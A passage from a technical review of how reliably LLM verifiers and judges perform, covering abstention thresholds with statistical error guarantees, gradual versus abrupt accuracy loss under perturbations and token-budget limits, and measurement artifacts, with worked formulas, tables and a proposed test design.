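A system can also accept only verdicts above some confidence threshold and abstain on the rest. With enough graded examples, statistics can limit the share of errors among the accepted items. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, calculates how many examples this takes. Let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable error rate, $\delta$ the allowed chance that the guarantee fails, and $G$ the number of thresholds tried. If all $m$ accepted examples are correct, a guarantee requires

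$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \frac{\delta}{G}.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing no errors in $m$ items if the true error rate is $\alpha$. With $\alpha = \delta = 0.10$ and 20 thresholds,

$$0.9^m \le 0.005, \qquad\text{so } m \ge 51.$$

All 51 examples must lie above the threshold, so the graded set usually has to be much larger. If 5% of the accepted examples are wrong, about 195 are needed.

Balaji tested confidence thresholds on GSM8K solutions from seven open models, using 67 to 158 graded problems to set the threshold. The verifiers were simple statistical models that predicted whether each solution was correct from its token probabilities or the solver's activations, rather than language models that wrote verdicts. Qwen3-8B had 74 graded problems, and the target was its usual error rate of 9%. The standard procedure could return a threshold only if the 58 highest-scoring solutions contained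 no errors, though about seven of the 74 were wrong. It almost always returned no threshold.

When the target error rate was three quarters of the solver's, the standard procedure accepted 5% of solutions on average. A better way of ordering the tests raised this to 16%. Shen found similar limits in question answering with 200 graded examples. Only 3 of 22 combinations of model and dataset could be guaranteed to have at most 20% errors, and none could be guaranteed to have at most 10%.

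Even a valid guarantee can mislead when the procedure rarely issues one, because every abstention counts as a success. If the procedure sets a threshold in only 5% of cases, all of those thresholds could be too lenient and the overall failure rate would still be below 10%. In one of Balaji's simulations, the procedure issued a guarantee in 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those guarantees were wrong.

The guarantee also assumes that new items resemble the graded ones. Balaji applied thresholds from GSM8K to other benchmarks, in 72 combinations of solver, benchmark and verifier. The error rate exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. The accepted solutions were typically wrong almost as often as all solutions to the new task.

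Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 solutions raised the error rate among accepted solutions to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the target in three of the four combinations that could be measured. Grading solutions chosen in the same way restores the guarantee, but the verifier then accepted at most 0.5% of these solutions in three of the four main cases.

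## Whether reliability falls gradually or abruptly

An error rate measured on clean inputs roughly predicts the error rate on slightly worse inputs only if reliability falls gradually. If it falls abruptly, a verifier can do well on every mild test and then fail on inputs only a little harder. Both patterns occur, and the same rule for single verdicts can produce either.

### Slopes and cliffs from one rule

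Suppose each correct verdict has a margin $m$, the strongest perturbation it can withstand, and flips when the strength $s$ exceeds that margin. A single verdict then always changes abruptly. Accuracy over many items is the share whose margin is still above $s$:

$$\text{Accuracy}(s) = \Pr(m > s).$$

As an illustration, take two invented sets of ten items, all judged correctly at first. In one set the margins are spread out, at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5. In the other they are clustered, at 4.55, 4.65 and so on up to 5.45. The average margin is 5 in both. The number of verdicts still correct at each strength is:

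| Strength of the perturbation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread margins | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Clustered margins | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reliability falls gradually when the margins are spread out and abruptly when they are clustered. The abrupt drop also depends on how closely the strengths are spaced. At strengths of 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and so on, the clustered set would lose one verdict at a time.

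Real judges partly fit this model. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) analysed 100,668 altered prompts based on 972 items, and took the margin from the probabilities the judge gave on the original prompt. Each additional 0.1 of margin multiplied the odds of a flip by 0.47, so the odds at a margin of 0.5 were about a twentieth of those at 0.1 ($0.47^4 \approx 0.05$). In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), six models answered questions with altered French wording. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong in the quarter of items with the smallest margins, under both light and heavy edits.

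However, probabilities are only a rough measure of the margin. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested ways to predict which verdicts would change when two answers swapped places. A probe on the judge's internal activations had an AUROC 0.108 to 0.126 higher than a baseline that included the verdict's margin. A verdict's margin can also depend on the kind of change. In the study of 972 items, the odds of a flip were 18.3 times as high after a change in sentiment as after a neutral note, but 3.1 times as high after an appeal to authority.

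Some verdicts may also flip back as the perturbation grows, which cannot happen in the model. For example, Tu and colleagues' judges reacted inconsistently to false sentences in a solution trace.

The choice of test items can also determine how accuracy falls. Accuracy will drop at the first small change if researchers select borderline items, but it may not drop at all if the items are easy for the verifier.

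### When reasoning runs out of tokens

One way to remove a model's reasoning by degrees is to limit the number of tokens it may write. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, divide accuracy under such a limit into two parts:

$$\text{Accuracy} = F \times A + (1-F) \times B,$$

where $F$ is the share of items on which the reasoning finishes in time, $A$ is the accuracy on those items, and $B$ is the accuracy on the rest. Their data come from solving problems, not from verification. Qwen3-8B had 512 tokens for each of 1,319 GSM8K problems and finished 37.4% of them. It got 99.0% of those right and 31.8% of the others, so

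$$0.374 \times 0.99 + 0.626 \times 0.318 = 0.569.$$

With the same $A$ and $B$, accuracy would be 0.92 if 90% of the reasoning finished and 0.39 if only 10% did. Accuracy is linear in $F$, so any abrupt drop must come from how $F$ changes with the token limit. If most items need between 900 and 1,100 tokens, lowering the limit from 1,100 to 900 will cut off nearly all of them. The margin model applies here too, with the unused tokens as the margin.

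In practice, $B$ also changes with the token limit. At 256 tokens, only 1.4% of reasoning traces finished, all with correct answers, and accuracy was 18.0%. $B$ was therefore about 0.17, roughly half its value at 512 tokens.

A model that runs out of tokens while reasoning can also score far lower than one that answers directly. With a 512-token limit, Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4% with thinking on and 95.5% with it off. With thinking on, it finished its reasoning on only 0.7% of the problems, so the low score comes from the interruption and doesn't show that the model needs long reasoning to solve grade-school problems.

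For a verifier, $B$ depends heavily on what the experimenter does with an unfinished check. Suppose 10% of checks finish and 95% of those are right. If every unfinished check counts as wrong, accuracy is 9.5%. If the experimenter forces a verdict on each unfinished check and those verdicts are right half the time, accuracy is 54.5%.

Another model may make better use of the unfinished text. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compared two ways of getting an answer from reasoning cut off at 1,500 tokens, using seven models and five multiple-choice benchmarks. Passing the text to Jev, a decision model, raised accuracy by 8.6 points over forcing the original model to answer, measured on the questions where reasoning was cut off. Some of that gain probably came from Jev's own knowledge. Jev scored 68.0% when given only the questions, compared with 65.5% for models forced to answer after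 500 tokens.

Unfinished reasoning can be a sign that the answer is wrong. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen3-4B up to 4,096 tokens for each GSM8K problem. The model ran out of tokens before finishing on only 38 of 1,319 problems, but its accuracy was 15.8% on those and 95.7% on the others. When the model checked its own answers in a second pass, accuracy rose to 52.6% on the unfinished problems and fell to 94.6% on the finished ones.

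### Budget curves for verifiers

Fewer studies have varied the reasoning budget of a verifier. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trained judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to reason before choosing the better of two answers. It then cut off the reasoning at various limits and allowed a further 100 tokens for the verdict, more than the 32B judge had needed on any item. Interrupted judges could therefore still give a verdict, which rules out missing verdicts as a cause of any sudden drop in accuracy. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with the limit at all three sizes.

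The same researchers trained direct judges on the same data. At 32B, the direct judge scored 90.4% overall and the reasoning judge 91.2%. The gap was much larger in the "Reasoning" category (90.9% against 98.3%), while the direct judge did better on "Chat Hard". The effect of removing reasoning altogether therefore depended mainly on the task.

More reasoning can also lower accuracy. Khalifa and colleagues made step verifiers recheck their work on 200 problems, and a model that hadn't been trained as a verifier scored lower after 16,000 tokens. Rao and colleagues' 1B verifier was also less accurate when its reasoning was longest, though that may be because the claims were harder.

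Reasoning effort makes little difference to the accuracy of some recent judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), whose judges include Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, reports an average accuracy of 96.5% at default effort and 96.4% at low effort. The judges make so few errors on this benchmark that additional reasoning has little room to help.

On the harder task of proof grading, Grayzel (2026) found in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* that reasoning effort made a large difference for GPT-OSS-120B but hardly any for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini agreed with human pass-or-fail grades on 84.0% of 200 proofs at both default and high effort, although high effort cost four times as much. The judges had a reference solution, which may have reduced their need for reasoning.

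A little reasoning can be worse than none. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), where GPT-5.6 models judged the work of computer-use agents, judges sometimes did better with no reasoning than with low effort. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a fuller curve for a model answering the questions of MMMU, a benchmark with images:

| Thinking budget in tokens | None | 1,024 | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
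| Accuracy | 68.9% | 61.6% | 67.7% | 72.3% | 75.2% | 76.0% |

Gradually lowering this model's thinking budget would make its accuracy decline slowly, fall below the level it reaches when answering directly, and then recover once thinking was off. A verifier could behave the same way. If so, having it give a verdict directly would be better than giving it too few tokens to finish a check.

### A scale whose top level is a different test

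Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered 100 GSM8K problems in seven ways, each at five levels of severity. Four models then solved the resulting 4,473 problems. Their accuracy declined gently through level 4 and dropped sharply at level 5:

| Model | Original problems | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 0.65 |
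| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Phi4-mini | 0.72 | 0.41 |

Level 5 includes a kind of question that the lower levels don't, which may explain the apparent breaking point. Six of the seven types of alteration keep the answer the same: paraphrase, typos, formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should refuse or point out the flaw. Each of its five levels uses a different flaw, from missing information at level 1 to an impossible premise at level 5. The models recognised missing information in 92 to 95% of cases, but three of them recognised impossible premises in only 7 or 8%, and Phi4-mini in 47%.

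A moderate number of such questions could explain the whole drop. If o4-mini kept an accuracy of 0.97 on everything else at level 5 and scored 0.08 on the impossible premises, those questions would need to make up

$$\frac{0.97 - 0.65}{0.97 - 0.08} = 36\%$$

of the level.

Conflicting instructions account for some of the drop too, so the true share could be smaller. But the levels of conflicting instructions also differ in kind, from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's command. On the other five types, where a higher level means more of the same change, o4-mini and Gemini never fell below 80% of their original accuracy. The weaker models did, GPT-4o-mini at the first level of irrelevant sentences and Phi4-mini at the second level of typos.

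*Jagged Judges* (2026) applies a similar scale to judges, starting with mild doubt and moving on to a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority and an invented consensus. A jump between two levels could mean only that one kind of pressure works better than another. The study also repeats the same kind of pressure over ten turns, which is closer to varying only the amount of pressure.

An abrupt change can also be correct, as when a document loses the evidence that settles a claim.

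### A check that doesn't fit its budget

Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, found a cliff with a clear cause. GPT-5.4 mini answered 1,000 questions about financial reports at 14 budgets, from 250 to 42,000 tokens, with each prompt token counted as about a sixth of an output token. One system made a single call to the model. The other first planned its search, then wrote an answer and ran it through a checker. At larger budgets it could also repair an answer that failed. The share of correct answers, in per cent:

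| Budget in tokens | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 42,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 0 | 18 | 20.6 | about 40 |
| Plan, answer and check | 0 | 0.1 | 24 | about 44 |

With 1,000 tokens, the second system usually used up its budget on the plan and answered only about 1 question in 100, but with 1,500 it answered every question. The jump therefore reflects the minimum number of tokens the system needs to run. Above that minimum, accuracy rose by about 20 points while the budget grew 28-fold.

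The checker applied fixed rules about citations, units and arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't measure how reliable a language-model verifier is. But a verifier that needs a long prompt or several calls also needs a minimum number of tokens, and a system given fewer will run out and appear to collapse.

### Errors inserted into the reasoning

Damaging the reasoning itself caused a milder decline. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open reasoning models at five points in their own correct reasoning. They inserted a wrong step, a false fact, random characters or unrelated text, or paraphrased what the model had written so far. Each model then continued from the altered text eight times.

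The models mostly recovered, and their results were near-perfect in many conditions. Early interruptions did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. When the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, separated by the model's own reasoning, most models' accuracy declined gradually and the two strongest stayed above 99%.

The experiments used only problems that all nine models had already solved, which, under the margin model, probably excluded many items with small margins. The results therefore show that secure answers withstand a good deal of damage, but reliability could fall more steeply on a set with more borderline problems.

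Paraphrasing was the most harmful change, even though it kept the meaning. It lowered accuracy more consistently than wrong steps or false facts did. It removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", which often came just before a recovery, and the models continued in the more confident style. How wrong a change looks is therefore a poor guide to how much it lowers accuracy.

Recovery also takes tokens, so under a fixed token limit, a gradual increase in the work of recovery can cause an abrupt loss of answers. After the researchers inserted a passage from Wikipedia, QwQ-32B's reasoning was 167% longer on average. At that rate, a 3,000-token solution would grow to about 8,000 tokens, and a model limited to 7,000 would fail even though it could have recovered with more.

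### How measurement shapes the curve

A comparison of two budgets can't show what happens between them. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small judges with budgets of 10 and 8,192 tokens. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, Qwen3-4B scored 71.4% with the small budget and 94.6% with the large one. The gain could have come within the first 100 tokens or built up slowly over thousands. In the Skywork experiment, testing only the smallest and largest budgets would have shown a gain of 7 points and missed the dip at 1,024 tokens.

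Scoring rules can make a gradual decline in reliability look abrupt. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that all-or-nothing scores could make abilities that improve steadily with model size seem to appear suddenly in larger models. The same applies to a verifier that gets credit for a ten-step solution only if it judges every step correctly. If its mistakes are independent, a fall in accuracy per step from 99% to 90% lowers its score from about 90% to 35%.

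Majority rules can also make a decline in reliability look steeper. von Recum and colleagues counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations were right. If each continuation's chance of being right falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the model's chance of counting as robust falls from 0.81 to 0.36.

A cut-off can also make a gradual decline look abrupt. Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the first level at which accuracy is below 80% of the original. A model that starts at 0.98 and loses 5 percentage points at each level would "collapse" at level 4, where its accuracy of 0.78 is just under the cut-off of 0.784, even though it lost the same amount at every level.

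Missing verdicts can also look like a collapse. Laddha and colleagues rightly excluded from their comparison the judges that always think before answering, because these never reached a verdict within 10 tokens. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) shows how to check a suspected collapse. A newer Mistral judge gave the same score to 93.3% of the proposals it rated. The researchers examined 252 of its replies and found no unreadable scores, cut-off text or repetitive loops. Its explanations also differed between proposals, so the loss of variation in the scores was real.

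A nearly flat average can hide many changes in individual answers. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) doubled the token limit for questions on accounting and auditing law from 8,192 to 16,384. Accuracy rose by only 0.21%, but 130 answers went from wrong to right and 103 went from right to wrong. Some such changes are random variation between runs. In four runs with the same settings, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the human graders in Grayzel's study ranged from about 83 to 88%, so a 3-point dip at one budget would mean little.

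A model may also use more or fewer tokens than the experimenter requests. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when prompted to use 256, and 735 when prompted to use 1,024. Actual use rose only 1.7-fold when the requested budget rose fourfold, so the flat accuracy in that experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a fourfold change in actual use.

### A test with many doses

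A better test would use several hundred claims with their evidence, half of them supported, and vary one measurable change, such as the number of irrelevant sentences added to the document. Each longer version would keep all the sentences from the shorter ones. The researchers would test at least ten amounts and add more where accuracy fell fastest. They would also run the unaltered items several times to see how many verdicts change by chance.

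For each item, researchers would record the amount of change at which the verdict first flips and whether it later flips back. They would also record the probability of each verdict for verifiers that answer directly, and the share of repeated checks that agree for verifiers that reason first. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that disagreement among repeated verdicts predicted which verdicts would flip, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.49 in four models.

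A second version would cut off the verifier's reasoning at different token limits. The verifier would get a separate token allowance for its verdict, and the researchers would count the tokens it actually used. They would test verdicts given without reasoning as a separate condition, because a verifier that was never asked to reason may do better than one that was interrupted. They would report unreadable verdicts separately at each limit.

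If verdicts flip at many different amounts of change and agreement among repeated checks weakens beforehand, reliability falls gradually and users get some warning. If most verdicts flip at nearly the same amount while agreement stays high, reliability falls abruptly, and users can't tell from the verifier's confidence. If many verdicts flip back and forth, and do so more often than in repeated runs on the unaltered items, a single margin per item is the wrong model for that kind of change.
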